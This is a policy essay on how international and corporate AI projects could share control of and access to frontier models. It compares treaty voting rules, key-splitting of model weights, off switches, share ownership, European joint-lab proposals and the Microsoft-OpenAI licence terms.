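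The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required more than a majority on 14 listed matters, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. Nothing on the list could pass without the Americans, but they always needed partners with at least 12.5 votes, whatever their own share. MacAskill could close the gap in his draft by copying this rule.

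Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 points together, so the United States needed some European votes. But if the members had not agreed within 60 days, the margin required on several matters fell to 8.5 points, and the United States could go ahead with the support of only those three countries. The Europeans therefore had time to bargain but could not block a launch indefinitely. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

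American dominance lasted less than a decade. The 1964 agreement obliged the members to negotiate permanent terms, which took effect in February 1973. Comsat lost the management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979, and regional satellite systems became more acceptable. *Article IX*, a copy of the new voting rules from the Japanese space agency JAXA, shows that no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever votes they held. The United States could still block the first route with its 40 per cent, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

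The United States had expected to lose influence. It accepted weaker terms later in return for a quick success in the space race and control over early choices, above all the type of satellite. The Europeans could accept American control at first because everyone expected European technology to improve, which would strengthen their position in the second negotiation.

MacAskill borrows this arrangement too. His treaty would be temporary, and the members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This promise would probably be worth less than it was in 1964, because if AGI made the United States far stronger, its partners would have less to offer in the second negotiation than in the first. Forethought concedes in its paper on Intelsat that Washington may be less willing to make this trade if it expects its dominance to grow.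 The allies would be wise to put the protections they need in the first treaty.

Intelsat is also weak evidence about disputes over who may use a jointly built system, because its founders wanted as many countries as possible to use the satellites. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, and armed forces mostly set up their own classified systems. ITAR, the American rules on arms exports, made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellites, even though the Americans led the organisation.

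In 2001 the members privatised Intelsat, which by then faced competition from fibre-optic cables and rival satellites. The treaty body that remained, ITSO, is supposed to ensure that the private company keeps serving the public. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) says that ITSO lacks the money to do its job and needs the satellite company SES to agree to provide enough. A government that sells an AI company and hopes to control it through a treaty could face the same problem.

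### Splitting the weights

A vote is of little use if the state with the data centre can ignore it. MacAskill therefore wants, "if technically feasible", to encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can read them unless two thirds of the founders agree.

The simplest way to do this is to encrypt the file with a key, a long secret number, and divide the key among the founders. MacAskill suggests dividing it by a method called Shamir's secret sharing. In its easiest form, a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the secret number, say 7, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7, but one holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

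With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project would give each founder one point on a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). If the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and the Netherlands want to release the weights but Germany, South Korea and New Zealand do not, the six can combine their points to recover the key and open the file. If the Netherlands changes its mind, the remaining five learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have, so four refusals are enough to keep the file closed.

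Under this method, all the founders' shares count equally, so any six of the other eight could open the file without the United States. Washington would presumably reject that. The project could instead split the key into two halves, give one to the United States and divide the other among the eight so that any five could recover it. Every release would then need the consent of the United States and at least five of the other founders, as the two voting conditions require.

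Split custody protects stored weights much better than weights in use, because the chips that run a model need its weights in readable form. A host that controlled the building could try to copy them from the machines. Chips with secure areas that even their owner can't read would make this harder, but the founders would have to rely on the chips' designers, most of them American. Once six founders have decrypted the weights outside these secure areas, a later vote can't undo it, because anyone present may have kept a copy.

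MacAskill's second safeguard is to give the leaders of all the founding states access to an off switch in every data centre. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. The switches are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres after achieving AGI. He does not say whether one leader could use a switch alone, which would let a single founder such as New Zealand halt the whole project. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the split weights.

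These safeguards would make the project's members less dependent on one state than the F-35 partners are. An ally with an off switch could stop everyone from using the model, but it couldn't restore its own access if the United States cut it off.

### What the members could use

MacAskill's treaty specifies who votes much more clearly than who may use the models. Countries in good standing could buy cheap but restricted hosted access. They would also receive a share of the profits, along with promises that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would get the same benefits, plus profits on their investment, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. Other countries would lose all trade in AI-related products. The treaty gives founders no better right to use the models than countries that have paid nothing. By contrast, the SeaSparrow partners ensured that each paying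 state could use the programme's products for its own defence.

The rules also protect allies better against a hasty release than against a withdrawal. The draft lists "when to deploy a model" as a major decision, but not when to withdraw one or limit someone's access. Unless the members read the clause broadly, these would be ordinary decisions that the United States could make with its 52 per cent. The treaty also does not exempt the project from national export controls like those that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026. As host of half the computing power, Washington could act on that half without winning any vote.

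Adding a clause that guarantees each founder a fixed amount of computing power for the joint model, from data centres outside the United States if necessary, would be fairly easy. The United States would want security exceptions, and the partners would then argue about what qualifies, as France and Germany have, but even a limited right would be better than none.

### Would the United States agree?

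MacAskill's main argument to Washington is that the United States would give up very little. It would share the cost with its allies, attract their researchers, secure its supply of chips, and keep most of the control over a project with few rivals. The allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, sell it to China, or close their markets to American AI. He considers such threats far outside current politics but believes governments would behave differently if they knew AGI was close.

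This is plausible, but the case for American participation does not fit well with the case for allied participation. If the United States keeps control of everything it cares about, the allies gain little by joining, but if four of them can stop a deployment that an American president considers vital, Washington gives up a great deal. The design works best if Americans value the other founders' money and equipment more than freedom of action on a short list of decisions. The administration that restricted Anthropic's models without publicly consulting any ally would probably not share that preference.

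MacAskill has become more hesitant about his proposal since he first wrote the note. He worries about slow and poor decisions, the unusual form of government, and the concentration of power in a single project. Other critics doubt that a project with many members could keep its technology from spreading. A reply to this objection, published with a forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, suggests a small membership, strict security duties for contractors and governments, and sharing encrypted pieces of the weights instead of all the technical information. The original Intelsat gave its members free access to inventions and technical data. An AI project that withheld them would be safer, but its members would learn much less, and learning was one of the main reasons for joining an arms programme.

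### A partnership modelled on the F-35

Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a more openly American project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Because he expects the cost of one cluster of chips to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, the United States, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies would pay for it together. He models the project on the F-35 programme, although he notes that it became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

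Belfield considers three ways of sharing power: consensus, one vote for each state, and votes weighted by contribution. He thinks Washington would reject them all because they could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The US government would therefore make the decisions, after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns later, and leave if dissatisfied. The data centres would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of security.

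Belfield suggests two ways for partners to use the model. The project could offer hosted access to users in all participating states. Or, if security were good enough, it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could fine-tune the model and serve their own users. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into the model.

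Licensed weights would give an ally far more security than the votes MacAskill proposes, because a Japanese company with a copy and enough chips could keep running the model after a dispute with the United States. The US government knows this, and the transfer would presumably need an American export licence. The government could offer some partners weights and others only hosted access, much as F-35 partners received different terms according to what they paid.

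The partners' influence would depend on the threat to leave. That threat would be serious from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, whose companies the project needs, but much less so from a state that contributes only money. Even these four would lose influence once their companies had delivered. Belfield's plan would give the partners regular chances to bargain, because they would begin with a pilot and then decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. A partner that left between stages would keep at most an older model. It would be unlikely to build its own if the project had priority or even exclusive access to the most advanced chips, as Belfield suggests for a later stage.

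Belfield ranks his proposed allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, and some depend on partners having more influence than he gives them. He argues, for instance, that allies would make it harder for an American leader to misuse the technology. They could make a secret plan harder to hide, but without a vote, a share of the weights or an off switch, they could not stop it. The F-35 partners are formally better protected, because the United States cannot change how that programme works without their agreement.

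### Buying shares instead of signing a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments could set up a treaty organisation in time. He would leave development to one or more companies and encourage people, funds and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could forbid unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

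Bostrom argues that ordinary property law is older and better tested than any new institution, and that wealthy American shareholders would resist a seizure that would also ruin them. A foreign government could invest without years of negotiation. Rival powers, including China, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. He is not strongly committed to the proposal and calls it "basically the status quo", which he thinks governments could improve by protecting investors more firmly.

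Shares do not guarantee much control, however. In Bostrom's example, companies could issue shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each and restrict those with more votes to founders or to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, ten with 1,000 votes each and the rest with one. The holders of those ten have 91 per cent of the votes. A foreign government with 200 one-vote shares owns a fifth of the company but has less than 2 per cent of the votes.

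Owning shares does not give a state the right to use the model. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales of advanced AI abroad, and that rival states might therefore build their own. A foreign state with shares would still collect dividends, which could become enormous, but its hospitals and armed forces would have no more access than those of a foreign state without shares. In June 2026, investors in Anthropic could not keep its models available to foreigners.

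Bostrom's extra protections would help more than the shares. He suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving a group of countries keys to those in the United States. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the machines would stop if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the machines would stop only if six countries stopped sending theirs. Under MacAskill's rule for opening the weights, four refusals out of nine are enough to keep them closed. The difference is reasonable, since shutting down a working system harms its users, while keeping the weights closed leaves things as they are.

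As Bostrom points out, a government could also seize a data centre on its territory as a last resort. If the weights were there in readable form, the government might even be able to keep the model running. But American officials would consider this risk before they allowed the company to send the weights abroad.

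## Proposals for a joint AI project without the United States

An ally that joined an American-led AI project would need the US government's goodwill to use the model, because American export law would still apply. Some researchers therefore want middle-sized democracies to build a frontier model without the United States. In December 2026 seven European governments launched a joint laboratory, though it is far smaller than any of these plans would require.

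### Four designs

The most expensive plan is by Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the American shutdown of two Anthropic models, proposes that the EU, Canada and Australia spend about $500 billion over four years to reach the AI frontier. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but Leicht doubts that they would risk their ties with Washington at the start. Other states could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights.

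*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which an Oxford research group published in November 2025, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI skills and resources but not enough to keep up with the United States and China on their own. It does not list the members. It proposes a few central research sites, with computing power spread more widely.

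*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes building on existing laboratories. Each country would choose a national entity, such as the French company Mistral or a public research centre. These entities would form a "Public AI Company", which would share the costly first stage of training and sell its products under one brand. Each entity would then adapt the joint model to its own language and run it in local data centres. The brief names ten possible members, including Canada, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland, but recommends starting with four laboratories.

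The fourth design already has government backing. The European Frontier AI Initiative, led by France, Germany and the European Commission, was announced in October 2025 and formally launched at a Berlin summit that November, according to the Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. Bertuzzi's *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026) reported that it was due to start in late March 2026, but it did not open then. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). EFAI appears to be the same project under a new name. It still needs approval for its legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which EU states can use to run a digital project together. Telecompaper's *EU countries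 team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

| | Leicht | Abecassis and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU, Canada and Australia first | Middle-sized AI states, not named | Ten named states and others | Seven EU states |
| Money | About $500 billion over four years | Tens of billions; no total | No total | More than €1 billion to start |
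| Who leads | About seven star researchers | Appointed managers, under the member states | Managers of a joint company | Depends on the legal body |
| Who holds the weights | No rule | Founders would decide | Each national entity holds its own version | Depends on the legal body |
| Who may use the model | Members first, then paying states and world markets | Members, perhaps according to contribution | Each country's users, through its national entity | Promise of open science |
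| Who may refuse an outside user | No rule | No rule | No rule | Depends on the legal body |
| What a departing member loses | Its early payments | No rule | No rule | Depends on the legal body |

### What it would cost

Leicht's total is a sum of rough guesses, which he expects to be right only to the order of magnitude. The largest item is $275 billion to $300 billion for three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. He allows $65 billion for about 3,000 staff, many of whom the project would have to hire away from American companies. Another $80 billion would go towards winning public support, for example through cheaper electricity or payments to regions that host data centres, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes". At $125 billion a year, the project would cost roughly half a per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. One year's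 spending would be about as large as the estimates for the entire failed Franco-German-Spanish fighter programme.

Abecassis and colleagues expect the infrastructure to need tens of billions of dollars. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. They also hope a partnership could save money by trying new methods, since the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the most advanced models on smaller budgets.

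Leicht considers the low training costs reported for Chinese models misleading, because they cover only the final run and not the experiments that led to it. He also thinks that a company with more chips would probably find any new method first. On cost, his argument is stronger than the Oxford group's. The group itself says that a leading laboratory may carry out several such training runs and cluster projects in a year, and its projection leaves out salaries.

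EFAI is a much smaller project. Its founding private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, have pledged €800 million over five years. The member states plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is less than half a per cent of the number Leicht thinks necessary, though the comparison is rough because the chips may differ. EFAI also has a different aim. Its founders present it as a non-profit research laboratory that will look beyond today's language models and give rise to new companies.

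Delay reduces what the money can buy. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by a European think tank that supported the plan, estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would rise more than sixfold between the announcement in October 2025 and the expected opening in spring 2027. The Oxford group assumes that training costs grow more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 each year, which would still mean an almost fourfold increase.

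### Who would run it

Leicht proposes that about seven founders with outstanding research records make the technical decisions and run the project like a private AI company. Each government would appoint a "project czar", a minister or senior official with an expert team. The czars would explain government concerns to the researchers and technical problems to the governments but would have no part in running the laboratory, a separation that the European fighter programme lacked.

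He would also buy roughly half of the members' existing AI sector for about $25 billion and merge the useful teams. This would be expensive, but it would avoid a problem that Germany never solved with Dassault. If the project owned Mistral, it would not need to negotiate for Mistral's background knowledge. However, Mistral's owners might refuse to sell, and the French government might not want France's best-known AI company absorbed into a joint project.

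Tan and colleagues would keep the national laboratories as separate members, which is cheaper and easier to start. They estimate that ten people could build a first product from existing models in three months, using about $150,000 worth of computing. But the laboratories would still compete for money and prestige at home. To limit this, the brief rules out permanent national quotas for contributions, which would be a departure from the workshare rule in most arms programmes. However, it leaves the structure of the company open, from a full merger to a loose federation in which each laboratory could keep its best methods to itself.

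### Who could use the model

Leicht's project would first serve its member governments and companies with high security needs. Governments might then have to push other domestic companies towards it, and later it would compete in world markets. He proposes no rule on who would hold the weights or whether a member could veto a customer. Because he would spread the data centres over several countries, each host state could apply its own export law. Canada might then serve a customer that Germany had refused, so the most permissive host would in effect set the export policy for all members.

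Abecassis and colleagues would guarantee members cheap access, but they leave the founders to choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They suggest that access could grow with a member's contribution. They also argue that a multinational project would share its technology more widely than a single state would, because members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold it from everyone. The Typhoon's history suggests that this depends on the decision rule. Members' differences widen access if any member may supply an outsider, but if every member must consent, a single objection can block the supply.

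Under the Airbus plan, each national entity would own and run its adapted model, much as Iberia owns and flies its aircraft. This would give members the most secure access of any of these designs, since no partner could switch off a model that runs on another's machines. Each member would also have everything it needed to supply the model to an outsider, and the main text of the brief has no rule against this.

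Military use also needs a rule. Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces, and they warn against relying on Meta's Llama models partly because the licence prohibits most military applications. But they do not say whether the partnership's own licence would allow military use. Leicht compares the finished project to "a vital defence contractor" but does not address the question, and the Airbus brief doesn't discuss armed forces in its main argument. The omission would matter most under hosted access, where a member that disapproved of a partner's war could cut off that partner's army. A clause like the SeaSparrow partners', which protects each paying state's use for its own defence, would prevent this.

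The obvious place for EFAI to settle such questions is the statutes of its new legal body. The founders have promised open science, but CFG had wanted the initiative to do security-sensitive work in-house and warned that its results would attract spies. The laboratory will have difficulty combining open science with such work. It is also unclear who will own what the laboratory produces. According to CFG, the early plan was to hand over successful ventures once "private capital can take over", and the new owners would then choose their customers. Tan and colleagues had already warned that foreign buyers can acquire companies that grew with public support. Their example was the purchase of the Finnish company Silo, which had used public supercomputers, by AMD, now one of EFAI's founding partners.

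### Publishing the weights

The members could avoid most export disputes by publishing the weights of their models. Anyone could then download and run the models, so no member could refuse a customer and no host could cut one off. Export laws also commonly exempt information that is already public. A member that left the project or fell out with its partners would keep the models.

Even if the members published the model, they would still have to settle the argument about outsiders before each release, and for all countries at once. A government that objected to one user could only oppose publication altogether, and it could not change its mind later, as Germany did over Typhoons for Saudi Arabia. If release needed every member's consent, the strictest member would have more power than it ever had over fighter exports, but only until publication.

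If the members published the model's weights, they would also give up much of what they paid for. A state that had contributed nothing would have the same model as one that had contributed billions, so governments would be tempted to let others pay. The project could still sell hosted access and support, but rivals could offer the same model more cheaply. The project would lose the bargaining power of being able to withhold access, and anyone could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Publication would conflict in particular with Leicht's plan, because he wants the members' shares in the company to become valuable, and with the Oxford idea of access in proportion to contribution.

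There is still a good economic argument for publishing the weights. Tan and colleagues point out that one person's use of a model does not use it up, and that its benefits to society can far exceed the developer's profits. On this view, governments should pay for models as they pay for roads. But even this brief does not commit the joint company to publishing its weights. It proposes starting from existing open models, and it describes open source as a way of producing software, not a business model.

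Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading AI states to resist the open release of models once they are capable enough to help people make weapons. The partnership's members would probably face the same pressure if its models reached the frontier. Open release is therefore most practical for models some way behind the frontier, which a government would also have least reason to keep from a foreign customer.

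### Keeping members in

Leicht expects the United States to try to break up the coalition by making offers to one member at a time. It might promise Britain, for example, large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He doubts Britain could resist, and thinks that losing a member halfway through would be worse than starting without it.

His remedy is to make the members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they cannot withdraw. In return they would own shares in the company, with limits on how early they could get their money back. A member that left early would lose what it had put in.

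If a state promises $50 billion, pays $30 billion at the start and leaves for an American offer two years later, the project keeps the $30 billion and has to replace only the remaining $20 billion. This protects the partners much better than the arrangement in the British-Italian-Japanese fighter programme, where Britain nearly stopped the work by releasing its money late. The payment is less effective at persuading the state to stay, because the state cannot recover the $30 billion either way. It will compare the American offer, plus the $20 billion it would save, with what its shares and its access to the model are likely to be worth. If the project is doing well, the state will probably stay. If the project is struggling, the shares will look almost worthless, so the payment will do least to keep the state in when the partners most need it to stay.

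Money is also the easiest contribution to lock in. A government cannot promise that its researchers won't resign, and its police and courts keep their power over a data centre on its territory. Leicht would spread the project over several countries partly to reduce this risk. He proposes no rule on whether a departing member could keep a copy of the weights, which might be worth more to it than the money it lost.

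Parliaments might not agree to pay in advance, since the Bundestag attached conditions even to a small payment for the European fighter. Leicht admits the device would be technically simple but politically difficult. The Airbus plan would require much less commitment, since a national entity that left would presumably keep its current model and lose only the next one. This would make it easier to join but also easier to leave.

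### Chips as a counter-threat

A project without the United States would still need American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes and assume that the supply will continue, but Leicht thinks that an administration willing to restrict its own companies' models might well stop the sale of chips to a project that aimed to match those models.

Leicht therefore proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would hold back supplies that the American AI industry needs. These include raw materials and the machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, that print the most advanced chips. If South Korea joined, they would also include memory chips. The threat would also be aimed at Nvidia, the main American chip designer, which depends on these supplies and has influence in the White House. Leicht hopes Nvidia would lobby for the project to protect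 its own business. The coalition would be asking only for permission to keep buying chips, and he thinks Americans who expected the project to fail would probably tolerate that.

Leicht recognises that this last assumption becomes weaker as the project succeeds, because American intelligence agencies would start to take the project seriously. The threat would also depend heavily on the Netherlands, because without Japan and South Korea the coalition's most valuable supply would be ASML's machines. The Netherlands would therefore bear most of the cost of carrying out the threat and would be the obvious target for an American offer. The threat would also work slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had, so the project should buy its chips early.

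The project would also depend on the United States for AI agents, which now do much of the programming in leading laboratories. It would have to rent American agents until it had good ones of its own, and Leicht budgets $3 billion for this over the first 18 months. An American company could refuse to supply them, or the US government could restrict them as it restricted Anthropic's models in June.

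### Is it worth attempting?

Leicht offers two readings of his plan. Readers who believe that frontier AI will determine which states are powerful, and that the United States will not reliably share it, can take the plan as a programme. Critics can take it as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that independence requires so much that no government will choose it. Leicht counts himself among the critics and predicts that, in the real world, "none of this will happen".

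Leicht still rejects a cheaper project that settles for staying a few months behind the frontier, which he thinks would have no good use. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, second-best models will not protect anyone, and if it doesn't, other countries can buy American ones. He had already accused the European Commission of watering down its frontier AI initiative before the seven governments launched EFAI.

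Abecassis and colleagues disagree, arguing that the investment "is not all-or-nothing". Even if a partnership did not reach the frontier, its members would gain better researchers, data and computing infrastructure, which they could use to adapt models for their own public services. Having their own model would also strengthen their position in negotiations.

The value of a second-best model depends on the task, so Leicht's choice between two extremes is too stark. A hospital that lost access to an American model could do most of its work with a model a year older, but an older model might not be enough for a team defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest ones. Leicht concedes that a weaker domestic model is useful for confidential data and slightly reduces American bargaining power. This supports modest projects such as EFAI or the Airbus plan, as long as governments do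 not present them as protection against every kind of American restriction.

For now, Leicht prefers that allies negotiate access deals, attract American investment and become better at using the models they buy. This costs far less than $500 billion and can begin at once, but the deals would be hard to enforce. As the EU learned with Mythos in June, a company cannot guarantee access that its government may forbid. A useful deal would therefore need Washington's signature, and Washington would probably insist on a national security exception. Leicht himself doubts that economic ties can bind the present administration.

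The two strategies also depend on the same limited bargaining power. The Dutch government could use ASML's machines to demand either chips for a joint project or access to American models, but would be unlikely to get both.

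## Microsoft and OpenAI: access rights between companies

The access agreement with the fullest public record is between two American companies, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in early 2023, according to Reuters. In return for the money and computing power it supplied, Microsoft received the right to use and sell OpenAI's models. The contract is secret, but the companies have published summaries of its main terms. They last changed those terms on 27 April 2026.

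### The terms in force

In April Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. The licence is free but no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can grant others the same rights. Two days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company had a frontier model "royalty free" and fully planned "to exploit it", according to a transcript from Microsoft (2026).

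Microsoft (2025) described the licence in more detail in October 2025. It covers a model's architecture and weights, the code for running and fine-tuning it, and OpenAI's technology for data centres. This lets Microsoft run and adapt a finished model on its own machines even if OpenAI stops helping. The F-35 partners got much less and never received the aircraft's source code.

Under the October terms, Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models. Dassault refused to share this kind of know-how with its fighter partners. Microsoft's research rights also cover models that OpenAI builds only for internal use. They last through 2030, or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has achieved AGI, if that comes first. After they expire, OpenAI could keep its strongest model from Microsoft by using it only internally. Members of a joint AI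 project would have the same problem if they had rights only to released models, and it could be serious if the lead laboratory used an unreleased model to develop the next one.

OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and its cloud service, Azure, gets new products first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need. Under this wording, Microsoft would keep its priority if it lacked a capability but decided to build it, and the companies could then disagree about how long a product should wait.

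OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit. The companies have not published the percentage or the limit. A news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts the share at 20 per cent. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analyst's note, puts the limit at $38 billion and forecasts that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. At 20 per cent, OpenAI would need $190 billion of revenue to reach that limit.

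The published terms do not give either company a veto over the other's customers. Microsoft could probably sell access to a customer that OpenAI had turned away, although the US government could stop them both, as it stopped Anthropic in June 2026. The companies have not disclosed whether Microsoft may continue after 2032 to run the models it already has.

### The AGI clause and the 2025 renegotiation

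OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit. Its early agreements with Microsoft therefore contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose important rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Only OpenAI's board could declare that it had, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The clause protected the non-profit's mission, but it also meant that a decision by OpenAI's board could deprive Microsoft of technology it had spent billions on. Willison (2026), a programmer who has traced the clause's history, describes a later test for AGI based on $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence, but a company could earn that much from systems far short of AGI.

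By 2025 both companies wanted new terms. OpenAI needed more capital and computing power, but it had capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake. It wanted Microsoft's support to become a more conventional for-profit company. Microsoft wanted its access to OpenAI's technology to continue after AGI. In June the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The companies also disagreed about whether Microsoft should get the technology of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools that OpenAI hoped to buy. They signed a non-binding memorandum in September, which Fortune (2025) noted had few details, and the final agreement in late October.

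OpenAI got its restructuring and more freedom to work with others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI could now develop some products with third parties, serve American national security customers on any cloud, and publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's licence would not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. But Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, through which customers' software sends requests to a model, on its Azure cloud. That right included API products that OpenAI developed with others.

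Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not define. Microsoft could also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier terms had evidently restricted.

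OpenAI limited what Microsoft could do with its technology. If Microsoft used it to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies gave no figure, but said these limits were much larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Limits that looked generous in 2025 could start to matter within a few years if training runs keep growing. They are still an unusually practical safeguard, because OpenAI cannot make Microsoft's engineers forget its methods, and auditors can measure how much computing power Microsoft uses more easily than they can tell whether it has used a particular idea.

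The October agreement also took the final decision on whether AGI had been achieved away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. TechRadar pointed out that nobody had explained who would choose the panel or how it would decide. Nadella told analysts that he did not think AGI as the contract defined it would be achieved "anytime soon" (CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

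An outside panel is still an improvement on the Franco-German-Spanish export agreement, which lets the objecting government decide for itself what counts as an exceptional case. But a great deal of money depended on the panel's judgement. A finding of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, as well as the computing limits on Microsoft's own models.

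### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

The next dispute concerned Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips. The two companies also agreed to build a service for AI agents on Amazon's cloud, even though Azure had the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API.

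They relied on a technical distinction between "stateless" and "stateful" systems. An ordinary API request is stateless, meaning that the model answers it without any record of earlier requests unless the customer sends that record again. An agent that works for hours needs a stateful environment, which keeps track of its actions, tool use and pending approvals. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* explains that Microsoft's exclusive right covered only stateless APIs, so the new environment fell outside it. OpenAI argued that agents also needed such an environment for practical reasons, which is plausible, but the distinction coincided with the limit of its contract with Microsoft.

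OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced its partnership with Amazon. According to OpenAI (2026), the Amazon deal changed none of the October terms, and Azure would host any stateless requests arising from the partnership. The arrangement lasted two months. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. A lawsuit would have been unusual because Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI, which was also one of its largest customers.

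In April Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products that it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were capped, but they would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI could no longer end them early. Microsoft gave up less than five years of exclusivity, since its exclusive rights were already due to end with AGI or after 2030, as Nadella had told investors in October (Microsoft). Within days, Amazon was offering OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on its cloud, according to Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*.

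The AGI clause clearly no longer applies to the revenue share, and it no longer matters for exclusivity, which has ended. Willison, Directions on Microsoft and The Decoder all concluded that the clause was gone, but this is less certain for the other two rights that depended on the panel. The April announcement does not cover research methods or the computing limits for Microsoft's own models. If the October terms still apply to these, a panel could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods before the end of 2030 and lift the limits on what Microsoft may train.

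Both companies have since reduced their dependence on each other, though not by much yet. In June 2026 Microsoft presented its own frontier models, which Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, linked to its new freedom to compete with OpenAI. More followed in November (Dotson 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*). Microsoft also sells models from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Nadella told analysts in July that "you can't be subject to the refusals of one model" (CRN, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). Still, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

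Over three years of bargaining, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced vague conditions with dates and amounts. They could do this because, throughout that time, each had something the other needed. An allied government that buys access to an American model would find it harder to reopen its contract, but it could follow the companies' example and ask for a licence to the weights until a fixed year, however capable the model becomes.

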